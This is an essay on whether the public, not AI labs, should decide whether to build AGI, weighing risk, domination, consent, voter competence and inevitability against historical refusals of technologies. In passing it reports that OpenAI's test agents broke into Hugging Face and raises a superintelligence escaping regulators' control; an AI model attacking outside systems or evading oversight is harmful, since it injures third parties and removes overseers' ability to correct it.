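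The argument from risk also raises a problem for democrats. If imposing the risk is wrong because people haven't consented to it, a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. The man with the revolver would still be doing wrong even if the rest of the street had voted to let him go ahead. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) offers a partial answer. Officials with democratic authorisation act for the whole community, and people who had a chance to take part in authorising them have a weaker complaint when a decision turns out badly. Some complaint remains, but nobody can negotiate separately with eight billion people, and a majority's refusal would also bind those who disagree, such as a patient who would gladly accept the gamble for the sake of a cure.

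### Power that answers to nobody

In December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were attacking the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, slashing tyres and throwing rocks. They feared for their safety, and a car had nearly hit one man's ten-year-old son. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use the protests to connect risk with domination. People can object to being exposed to danger and also to living at the mercy of whoever can expose them to it.

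The second grievance belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to Roman thought, in which a slave was unfree no matter how much the master allowed, because the slave had no legal standing to choose regardless of the master's wishes. Unlike the argument from risk, this one would apply even if AGI were perfectly safe and the people running the labs were entirely benevolent.

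Anthropic's abandoned pledge on safeguards may well have made people safer, but only for as long as the company chose to keep it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the labs' voluntary commitments a failing grade for legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, because the labs define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. It rates the labs' ability to correct themselves more favorably, since several have delayed or restricted releases. The paper also criticizes the lack of a forum in which the labs must justify their safety decisions, though California's lawsuit has since given OpenAI one.

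*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who defend Anthropic because it decides carefully and publishes its reasons are confusing transparency with legitimacy. The constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude may be thoughtful, but readers who disagree with it cannot overrule it.

*Digital Domination* (2025) suggests giving users more control over the algorithms they deal with, partly because customers will choose companies that offer it. That might work for a news feed, but it does little about AGI, which could affect people who never use it and so have no settings to change.

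The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the republican account, arguing that people in such cases resent being made somebody's inferior rather than losing freedom. The disagreement matters a good deal to Pettit but much less here, because a company that can remake everyone's life without answering to them is objectionable on either account.

Governments dominate people too. Amodei told CBS he was worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and the Pentagon's campaign for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models suggests he had reason to worry. A defence ministry with a secret AGI programme would fail Pettit's test as badly as any lab. The objection to domination also does not, by itself, show that the public should vote on whether to build AGI. Courts, inspectors and competition law can hold companies accountable, so someone who objects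 only to domination might accept AGI built by a well-supervised company.

### Where the line might fall

A printer, a network engineer, a virologist and an astronomer can all change other people's lives without asking them. Comparing these cases helps show how broadly premise 3 can apply.

Johannes Gutenberg chose to print with movable type, and his invention helped to remake European religion, science and politics in ways nobody could have reversed. Premises 1 and 2 both apply to his choice, yet hardly anyone thinks he should have asked permission. This is partly hindsight, but nobody in the 1450s could have foreseen the effects, which came about through the later choices of countless writers, readers and rulers. Any authority with the power to forbid the press would also have been a censor. So the size of an invention's effects cannot be enough to require a vote.

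The internet is a harder case. American public money paid for much of its early development, but no electorate decided that it should connect the world. It grew in small steps, and governments could change the rules as it grew, which counts against the need for a vote beforehand. Yet Lazar describes how companies came to govern what people can see, say and do online through systems that users can barely inspect. One can believe that the first engineers needed nobody's permission and still feel that the public later missed its turn to decide without anyone noticing.

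Suppose a laboratory plans to make a flu virus more contagious in order to study it. The scientists can describe in advance the disaster an escape could cause, people outside the laboratory cannot opt out of the risk, and nobody can reverse an escape. Most of us would want someone outside the laboratory to be able to forbid the work, though probably a biosafety regulator rather than voters in a referendum. Specialists can make such a decision under public authority, provided that the law lets them refuse permission and an elected official is accountable for what they do.

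Anyone who sends a powerful radio message to the stars takes a risk on everyone's behalf and cannot recall the signal. The chance that anything hostile is listening may be minute, but nobody knows. The risk grows when many groups can each decide alone. Suppose sending is unsafe, six groups could do it, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one transmits is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The same reasoning applies to AI labs. Even if each lab were quite careful, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody.

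A rule that roughly fits these cases would require prior approval when an activity carries a foreseeable chance of grave harm, outsiders cannot escape the harm by keeping away, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The press and the internet would not need approval under this rule, but the virus clearly would. The radio signal would need it only if a tiny chance that no one can estimate counts as foreseeable. Almost all ordinary inventions would clearly be exempt. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) measures power by how much it can do to people (including the risks it exposes them to), how much of their lives it reaches and how many of them are subject to it. All three vary by degree, so the line is still blurry and some public body would have to choose the cut-off.

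Where AGI falls depends on disputed facts. People who expect it to spread slowly, with time to fix mistakes, will compare it to the internet, while those who fear a superintelligence that nobody can control will compare it to the virus. The labs are badly placed to argue for the first view. Sidley, the Daily Maverick columnist who quotes Harris, also quotes Altman calling AI "one of the most transformative and potentially dangerous technologies in human history". Executives have reasons to exaggerate the importance of what they sell, but if Altman means this, he has placed his own product among the technologies dangerous enough for the public to decide on.

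### Must "all" mean all humanity?

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, said in February 2026 that the future of AI could not be left to a few countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", the Daily Maverick reported. An American vote on AGI would take the decision away from the billionaires but leave it with one country, which has only about 4% of the world's people. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) notes that two well-known essays about what AGI will achieve prominently feature people in poor countries, whom it will rescue from disease and poverty. Those people had no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable.

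Dahl saw this difficulty in 1970. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl found the idea troubling, and later writers have tried to narrow the principle. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), Angell and Huseby separate the question of which interests count from the question of whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* (2024), Warren counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. These limits would keep most foreigners out of a dispute about an American zoning law, but they would exclude few people from a decision about AGI, which would affect the essential interests of nearly everyone alive if it did what either its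 builders or its critics expect. It would also affect people not yet born, who cannot vote, and Goodin concludes that democracies must protect such people by limiting what present majorities may do.

Stilz objects that outsiders do not share a community's values and priorities, so giving them influence can destroy its self-determination. That is a good reason to exclude foreigners from decisions about a country's schools, but a poor one for excluding them from decisions that put their lives at risk.

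In *Defining the demos*, Saunders would leave electorates as they are but limit what they may do to others, just as a person's freedom ordinarily doesn't include injuring a neighbour. Americans could then take risks with their own future but not with Kenya's. Since an uncontrollable AGI would also endanger Kenyans, Americans could build AGI only once it was safe enough that Kenyans had no fair complaint. This limit could be stricter than a world vote, in which a global majority might accept the danger on everyone's behalf.

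Governments could also decide jointly for their peoples, if rivals can agree. Until they do, a national decision not to build AGI would have much more authority than a decision to build it. Refusing may deprive foreigners of benefits but doesn't put them in danger, while building AGI exposes people who had no vote to whatever goes wrong.

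## Has the public already consented, and is it fit to decide?

Defenders of the labs would have reasons to keep the decision away from voters even if no rival were racing to build AGI. The simplest is that the public has already consented by using the labs' products.

### Consent through use

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and more than a billion people now use AI. Most of them chose to try it, and many pay for it. How people spend their time and money is often better evidence of what they want than what they tell a pollster. Sam Altman made a similar point when Axios asked him in April 2026 why people should trust him. He said OpenAI believes in "the democratization of AI", meaning putting the tool in people's hands and letting them work out what rules society wants, according to The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*.

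In 2024, Vox reporter Sigal Samuel disputed the argument that people have consented to AGI by using AI products. She wrote that consent normally means informed consent, and that people often adopt a technology because they fear falling behind without it. Even freely choosing to use a chatbot does not mean agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

Medical ethics has a stricter test for consent. Hugging Face's *From Hippocrates to AI* explains that a patient's consent is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily and is capable of deciding. Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, told Dazed that consent must also be specific and revocable.

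Users can give informed consent without knowing how a model works, just as a patient can join a drug trial without knowing any chemistry. But the doctors must tell her that the drug is experimental and what might go wrong. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) uses this kind of research as a model for consent to AI. Signing up for a chatbot involves no comparable disclosure, and Samuel doubts that many users know even about its energy use.

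Whether people use AI voluntarily is less clear. *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) describes Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who had to produce about 15 posts a day. Williams objected to AI on environmental grounds, and her employer did not strictly require it, but the workload made it hard to avoid. She was under pressure to use AI, though perhaps not coerced. Similarly, shopkeepers who dislike card payments accept them because customers expect to pay by card, but nobody has wronged the shopkeepers.

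Even so, use under this sort of pressure reveals very little about whether people want the technology to exist. Williams might have liked best a world in which nobody used AI, and liked least a world in which everyone used it except her. With those preferences, she would use AI once everyone else did, just as she would if she were delighted with it. Her use therefore shows only that she prefers using AI to being left out.

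Treating use as consent is hardest to defend because consent should be specific and revocable. A parent who asks a chatbot for a grocery list has agreed only to that use. Samuel contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which does a single task such as translation. That contrast is too simple, since today's chatbots already do many tasks, but a person can still welcome this year's model without welcoming a successor that outperforms everyone. She also could not revoke her consent to AGI by canceling her subscription. And a billion users could not consent for the several billion people who have never used a chatbot.

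Mass use does show that people value the AI they have. A government that took it away would need a very good reason.

### The market as a vote

In a November 2026 column, the conservative website Townhall answered Anderson Cooper's question about who elected Amodei and Altman by saying that nobody did and nobody should have. The column describes the free market as a different form of democracy, which punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones, while government regulates the effects. It argues that voters cannot see what does not yet exist, and that a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing because fear tends to outweigh everything else.

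A market lets a minority buy what most people think is pointless, whereas a referendum imposes one choice on everyone. Companies can also try an idea and drop it if it fails, but a public that votes in advance has to guess whether it will work. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) describes an 1889 cartoon in which electricity is an "unrestrained demon" and a lineman's body smoulders in a tangle of wires. Voters who had just seen that cartoon might well have banned electric light.

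New York responded to such deaths by cutting down dangerous overhead wires, and electric light remained in use, so frightened people do not always choose prohibition. Samuel adds that inventors went ahead without asking partly because consulting the public was so hard before mass communications. A vote on AGI also does not commit anyone to a vote on every invention. A rule that required approval only for grave, inescapable and irreversible dangers would not have applied to the telegraph.

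A deeper problem with the market argument is harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Suppose a customer values a service at $100 and it costs $60 to provide. The sale leaves buyer and seller $40 better off between them. If it also does $90 of damage to strangers, everyone together is $50 worse off, but the sale still goes ahead because the strangers have no part in it. Hugging Face was in the strangers' position when OpenAI's test agents broke into it, and no OpenAI customer could have prevented the break-in by choosing more carefully what to buy.

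Lawsuits can correct this by making companies pay for the damage they do. This works for moderate harms, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, or for damage that exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 trillion. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, a hundredth of the total.

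Competition might also stop working as a check. The political economist Andy Hall argues in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that people can sue, regulate or outcompete a drug company that behaves badly, but a developer with a decisive lead in AGI might escape all three.

The Townhall column makes an exception for questions about who gets power and what limits that power has, which it would leave to voters. If AGI would give its owners as much power as many of them expect, then by the column's own test, voters should decide whether to build it.

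### Do voters know enough?

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that if a jury convicted a man without listening to the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because he was a Muslim, he would have no duty to accept the verdict and the state would have no right to enforce it, even if he happened to be guilty. Brennan derives a competence principle from this example, under which nobody may use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, when those deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or when they decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

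Brennan applies this principle to voters. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks we have a basic right to govern ourselves but not others. In his view, an electorate that chooses ignorantly therefore wrongs those who must live with the result. He favours epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. A Cato Institute review of his work describes two versions, one with an exam that citizens must pass before voting and one with a council of knowledgeable people that could veto democratic decisions. Brennan concedes that people could reasonably object to any such test but considers restricted voting less unjust than letting everyone vote.

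AGI seems to fit his argument well. Few decisions have higher stakes, and most voters could not explain how a company trains a model, let alone judge whether the company could control it.

But the competence principle only gives a reason to deny power to the incompetent. Brennan explained in a comment on Econlib (2011) that he does not claim expertise gives anyone power over others. So even if voters are unfit to decide about AGI, it does not follow that Amodei or the labs may decide for them.

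The labs might also fail the test. Brennan's 2011 version covers decisions backed by force, so a company could say that it threatens nobody. But in an interview with the journalist Sean Illing, he applied the principle to anyone who exercises power over anyone else. The principle also requires competent people to decide competently each time. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he worried about a colleague bringing him a half-page memo and giving him two minutes to choose A or B. He imagined saying that he had to eat lunch, choosing B, and later finding out that no other decision had mattered as much. He was describing a fear about the pace of work, not a habit, but a decision made that way would fail the test.

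Another reply is that voters can choose ends and leave the means to specialists. Christiano (2015) discusses a similar political division of labour in *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*. Daniel Colson, who runs the nonprofit AI Policy Institute, told Samuel that policymakers should ask voters which direction they want society to go in, rather than take technical solutions from them. For example, voters can say how much danger they would accept for a cure for cancer without knowing any computer science.

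Almost everyone who wants AGI wants it as a means to something else, such as cures, wealth or national strength, and whether it would deliver these safely is partly a factual question. The division of labor between voters and specialists works best if voters decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit, and specialists then report whether a particular project stays within those limits. A yes-or-no referendum would require voters to do both.

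Voters can also learn. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups of people who think differently can reach better answers through deliberation than individual experts can. Brennan (2016) says in *Against democracy* that the research points the other way, and that political participation and deliberation tend to make people more irrational, biased and mean. Much must depend on the setting. An argument on social media and a citizens' assembly that spends several weekends hearing witnesses are both deliberation in some sense, but they probably affect people differently.

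Defenders of majority judgment often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, since they influence one another and may not be competent. Experts could also use the theorem to defend a vote restricted to themselves. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, so it might apply to whether a system is controllable, but not obviously to how much risk is worth taking.

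Steingrüber and Baum discuss who should choose an AI's values, rather than whether anyone should build it, and they lean towards combining experts with the public. One way to do this for AGI would be to require approval from both. Suppose voters would wrongly approve a dangerous system 40% of the time and an expert panel 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve it only 8% of the time. But requiring both approvals would also block more safe systems. If voters and experts wrongly reject safe systems at those same rates, at least one of them would reject a safe system 52% of the time. Whether the added protection justifies those rejections depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay, which is again a question about values.

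Even if experts made better decisions, that alone would not give them the right to decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes this point about a superintelligence that produced better policies than any parliament, and it applies equally to clever humans. The paper cites Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. One Econlib commenter wrote that if being an expert doesn't justify power over others, being a non-expert doesn't either. That is true, but the case for giving everyone a vote rests on their equality, not on their lack of expertise.

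### Freedom of research and enterprise

Many people would resist a public veto even if voters were wise. Freedom of inquiry, like freedom of religion, protects people from majorities. If a majority could forbid any research it found frightening or distasteful, scientists would be free to do only popular work. New Humanist warns that when frightened democracies turn to emergency powers, law can become tyranny, and that the damage may outlast the fear. The freedom to run a business has a weaker claim to protection than freedom of inquiry, but most liberal societies still expect the state to give a reason before it closes a business.

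These freedoms protect some parts of AI development more than others. A chemist may study explosives and publish her findings, but she may not store tonnes of them at home. Similarly, a theory of general intelligence is an idea, while training a frontier model is an industrial operation that can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a similar distinction in a paper in *Science* that New Humanist quotes. They would protect low-risk research and uses, and direct the most pressing scrutiny at the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers.

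A narrow restriction is easier to justify. Keep The Future Human, which argues that companies should stop short of AGI, says they could still build specialised tools, passive systems that answer questions, and general systems that are not superhuman. This would leave AI companies with a great deal to sell. The restriction would still forbid some work that might turn out to be harmless, so the danger has to be credible as well as large.

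Liberals usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a freedom. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* reverses this for AGI and requires its proponents to show that the risks are manageable. Drug companies face a similar burden, and few people think it abolishes the freedom to study medicine. But regulators tell drug companies what evidence would be enough. If no experiment could ever satisfy the public, the burden on AGI's proponents would amount to a ban.

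Danger is a better reason for overriding these freedoms than dislike or economic loss, because a government could not compensate people if an AGI killed them. Garrison Lovely of Obsolete may be right that no public would choose a technology designed to replace its labour, but candle makers had no right to stop electric light, and governments can tax the winners to support the losers. The comparison is imperfect because replacing most work at once would be far more disruptive than ordinary competition, but a government would still have to explain why compensation was not enough.

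Refusing to build AGI could also harm people. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that it "doesn't sit right" with him to give up the medical cures AI might bring. A temporary ban might only delay those cures, but some patients would die waiting for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out what a ban could look like and accepts that it would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, potentially for decades.

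### Are governments worse?

The remaining objection is that the governments that would act for the public are often slow, and they command armies and police. In the February interview Amodei told Patel that representative governments could in principle have a say in the constitution that guides Claude, but that he would not do it now "because the legislative process is so slow". He was discussing the rules for a model's behaviour, not whether to build it.

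Slowness is a serious drawback in setting rules of behaviour, because models change every few months. In deciding whether to permit building, its effect depends on what labs may do in the meantime. Delay now amounts to approval because labs don't have to wait for a licence, but it would amount to refusal if they did. A slow legislature could then keep a ban in force long after engineers had solved the problem that justified it, though this is a different drawback from being unable to keep up. Governments can also move quickly when they want to. Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* reports that OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request.

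Abuse of power is the more serious worry. Amodei shares it, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has given libertarians a good example. Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the military promised not to use its technology for autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance. Reason reports that Defense Undersecretary Emil Michael complained of being "dependent on this one provider" with policy preferences of its own. A private company was restraining the state, which it could not have done if the state had owned the models.

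Governments may also acquire a financial interest in letting AGI development go ahead. OpenAI executives have reportedly discussed giving the United States 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. The Doomsday Moat objects that any restriction costing OpenAI revenue would then reduce the value of a public asset. A regulator in that position would have some of the same reasons as shareholders to allow development.

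Reason concludes that companies should program AI to respect liberty, because neither regulation nor government control is safe. That may be worth doing in any case, but it leaves control with whoever does the programming. Hall compares Anthropic, which can rewrite Claude's constitution at will, to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose enlightened views did not bind his successors.

The public can have the power to forbid AGI without owning it. Authority to refuse a licence does not give an official a system for spying on people, provided that the ban also covers the government's own laboratories. If the ban exempted them, it would give the state a monopoly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its plan carries some risk of authoritarianism, but judges the present course to be riskier.

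Constitutions deal with dangerous authority by dividing it. Hall's example is England after 1688, when the Crown could no longer change taxes or the terms of its loans without Parliament's assent. The arrangement lasted because Parliament controlled the money and could credibly threaten to remove the king, so both sides had reasons to keep to it. A similar division for AGI might have one agency issue licenses and another carry out inspections, while courts hear appeals and the legislature can dismiss the officials. New Humanist adds that democratic laws should be limited in scope and reversible. It says the EU's AI Act was properly voted on and includes a right to complain, but faults it for lacking an expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

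Amodei told CBS that he agrees with people who find it strange that a private company is building this technology. Lovely finds Amodei's openness to joint governance much too mild, and asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use.

Dividing authority takes time, and it may not work if the technology arrives first. Hall thinks a company with systems able to outthink regulators and sway public opinion could escape any checks imposed afterwards. A government with the same systems could too, and it would also control the police.

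## Can a society refuse a technology that is possible and useful?

The case for a public decision about AGI assumes that building it is a choice, which many people in the industry doubt. In 2019 Sam Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. According to the inevitability thesis, someone will build AGI whatever anyone else decides. If that is true, a vote against building AGI would not prevent it.

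### Eventually, soon, or no matter what

Some people who call AGI inevitable mean only that somebody will build it eventually. The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the inevitability thesis in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), but concedes that nobody can rule this out over many millennia. Even if somebody will eventually build AGI, a society can still influence when. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds it. The average wait is then ten years, and the chance that AGI arrives within twenty years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a law cut the yearly chance to 1%, the average wait would be a century and the twenty-year chance about 18%. AGI would still be almost certain within a thousand years, but the law would make a large difference to people alive today.

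Others mean that AGI will arrive soon. Forecasts about technology like this one usually assume that governments will carry on much as they are. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 could prove correct because nobody tried to stop it, so the forecast isn't a reason not to try. A short timeline does make a public decision harder, since legislation can take years.

The claim that AGI is inevitable would defeat the case for a public decision only in its strongest form, which is that no decision can change when or how AGI arrives. If AGI were inevitable but decisions could still change how it arrives, a vote on whether to build it would be pointless, though the public could usefully decide on safeguards.

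Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, comes close to the strongest version of the claim that AGI is inevitable. According to Lovely, it derives this inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics, and its manifesto says of "technocapital" that "this engine cannot be stopped". Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. This is true in countries with and without nuclear power stations, so the law doesn't predict which machines people will build.

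Altman's remark is more plausible if he meant that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible and useful. But anyone who looks only at technologies that exist will easily find support for this. Lovely points out that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was available more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. People did not know it was worth doing. He also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that if the United States had not built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, it is unclear when or "possibly even if" anyone would have. Given how many countries later wanted a bomb, it is hard to believe that nobody would have built one, but doubt about when is reasonable.

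Lovely also asks why people who think AGI is inevitable bother to convince anyone. They might have a good reason, since people who are sure a hurricane is coming also try to convince others. A more useful question is whether societies have refused technologies they could have built and that some people badly wanted.

### Refusal by public bodies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes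 of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The pause delayed biologists' work by some months, and they made the decision almost entirely among themselves.

Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research, and in June and July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two overflowing public hearings. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required the two strictest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

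The council also set up a review board of residents. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research, but the city manager rejected this in a memo from the City of Cambridge (1976) because he feared antagonism between them. According to Cambridge Day, the seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions.

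The council put their recommendations into law by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments too dangerous even for a P3 laboratory with specially weakened bacteria. It also created a committee to oversee all recombinant DNA research in the city and allowed the health commissioner to close laboratories that broke the rules. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had proposed a total ban and lost. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that the city could not stop the research because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont".

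Belmont borders Cambridge, so Ackerman was probably right that a ban in Cambridge would have moved the work rather than ended it. But the city could change how scientists did the work, which the strongest inevitability thesis says is impossible. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived the board in 1980 to consider companies' plans to manufacture products with recombinant DNA. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The review gives some support to the view that ordinary people can decide about difficult science, but the board approved what many scientists already wanted, so it never had to enforce a refusal.

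Austria's voters refused a nuclear power station after it had been built. A government led by the conservative People's Party decided in 1968 to build the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. It was finished and had all its permits by June 1978, when the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP* by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. PLAGE says the strongest argument for switching the plant on was "We can't waste all that money!"

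hdgö's *1974–1978*, an account by the House of Austrian History in Vienna, says that Kreisky first tried to win over individual opposition members of parliament and failed. He then called the vote, but not out of democratic principle. The People's Party had by then turned against the plant its own government had chosen to build. Kreisky also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. On 5 November 1978, on a turnout of 64%, 50.47% voted against starting the reactor. The margin was about 30,000 votes, and some of those were presumably votes against Kreisky.

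Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Kreisky and his successors still looked for ways to start the plant. The owners agreed to liquidate the company in 1985, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster ended the efforts to start the plant. NPP Zwentendorf, the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion. A Federal Constitutional Act later banned building nuclear power stations or starting existing ones (Austria, 1999).

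Austria gave up nuclear electricity but still faces some of the danger. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Regulatory and Institutional Framework for Nuclear Activities* (2016) explains that Austria's interest in nuclear safety now mainly concerns power stations in neighbouring countries. A country that refused AGI while others built it would have the same problem on a larger scale. It would also have to decide earlier than Austria did. Austrian voters could safely wait until their reactor was finished, because a reactor that has never started is harmless. AI agents can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

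In 1971 the United States Congress refused a technology by ending federal funding for it. The government had been paying for prototypes of a supersonic transport, a 300-seat rival to the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. In March the House of Representatives voted 215–204 against further money, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. President Nixon then lobbied senators one by one. Time's *THE CONGRESS* describes a "Dear Margaret" letter in which he told Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was rescinding an order to close a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed it to reporters. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had previously voted for the plane, voted against it and explained that his mail was heavily against it.

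Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971) records that the Senate refused the money, 51–46. Voteview also shows that the House voted 201–195 in May to revive the project, but a week later the Senate removed the $85.3 million, 58–37.

Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, said the Senate's vote against funding could be taken as a reversal of America's tradition of leading in technology. The Soviet Union, Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliners, but the United States lost little by stopping. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and only two airlines bought the British-French Concorde.

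Congress had not forbidden anyone to build the SST, but no American company went ahead without the subsidy. Frontier labs do not depend on a subsidy from Congress, since Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares. Stopping them would take a ban, and passing one is much harder than refusing a subsidy. The Senate could end the SST by itself because the funding needed the approval of both chambers, while a ban on AGI would have to pass both and normally be signed by the president.

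American regulators also banned civil supersonic flight over land in the 1970s because of the noise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since proposed a noise standard that would open the way to such flights, on the grounds that new aircraft can fly without a sonic boom (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The FAA hopes to have final rules by mid-2027, which would end the ban after about half a century. People can refuse a technology for a reason and reconsider when the reason no longer applies, so lifting this ban would hardly be an argument against bans.

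### Prohibitions that somebody broke

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries responded by banning human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against it. Even so, Lovely notes, nobody has produced a cloned person, although it has been technically possible for more than a decade. Few people want one badly enough, since most couples who cannot conceive have other options, and a clinic that tried it would risk disgrace and possibly prosecution.

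Scientists had also broadly agreed that nobody should yet alter the genes of a child before birth. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done so to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and it sentenced him to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal law to specifically prohibit implanting edited or cloned embryos. Other scientists have not been quick to follow him, so punishment may have preserved the norm, but it could not undo the births. If a single AGI could do irreversible damage, a ban strengthened only after someone had broken it might be useless.

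Governments made a more ambitious attempt at refusal with biological weapons. Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile them, but it did not provide for inspectors. Governments were giving up a weapon that was hard to aim and might infect their own troops, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

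The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Most countries appear to have kept the agreement, and a leader today would be ashamed to announce a germ weapon. But one of the two most powerful states broke it for almost two decades without being caught, because a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory.

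### "We have no choice"

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American officials began to argue about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Scientists expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

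The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, favoured an unqualified commitment not to build a bomb that "might become a weapon of genocide". They said it was by no means certain the Russians would have one within a decade, and the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if they used it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi would have made the commitment conditional on a similar Soviet pledge. They thought other countries could probably detect a test if anyone cheated.

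The commission usually decided such questions itself. But in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum its chairman sent to President Truman, the commissioners wrote that they had a duty to put this one to him because its implications were so far-reaching. They recommended against the bomb by three to two, and even the two dissenters wanted to approach Moscow before going ahead. All five considered public discussion necessary. One of them, Henry Smyth, added that the decision "cannot and should not be secret", and that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than an all-out commitment to it.

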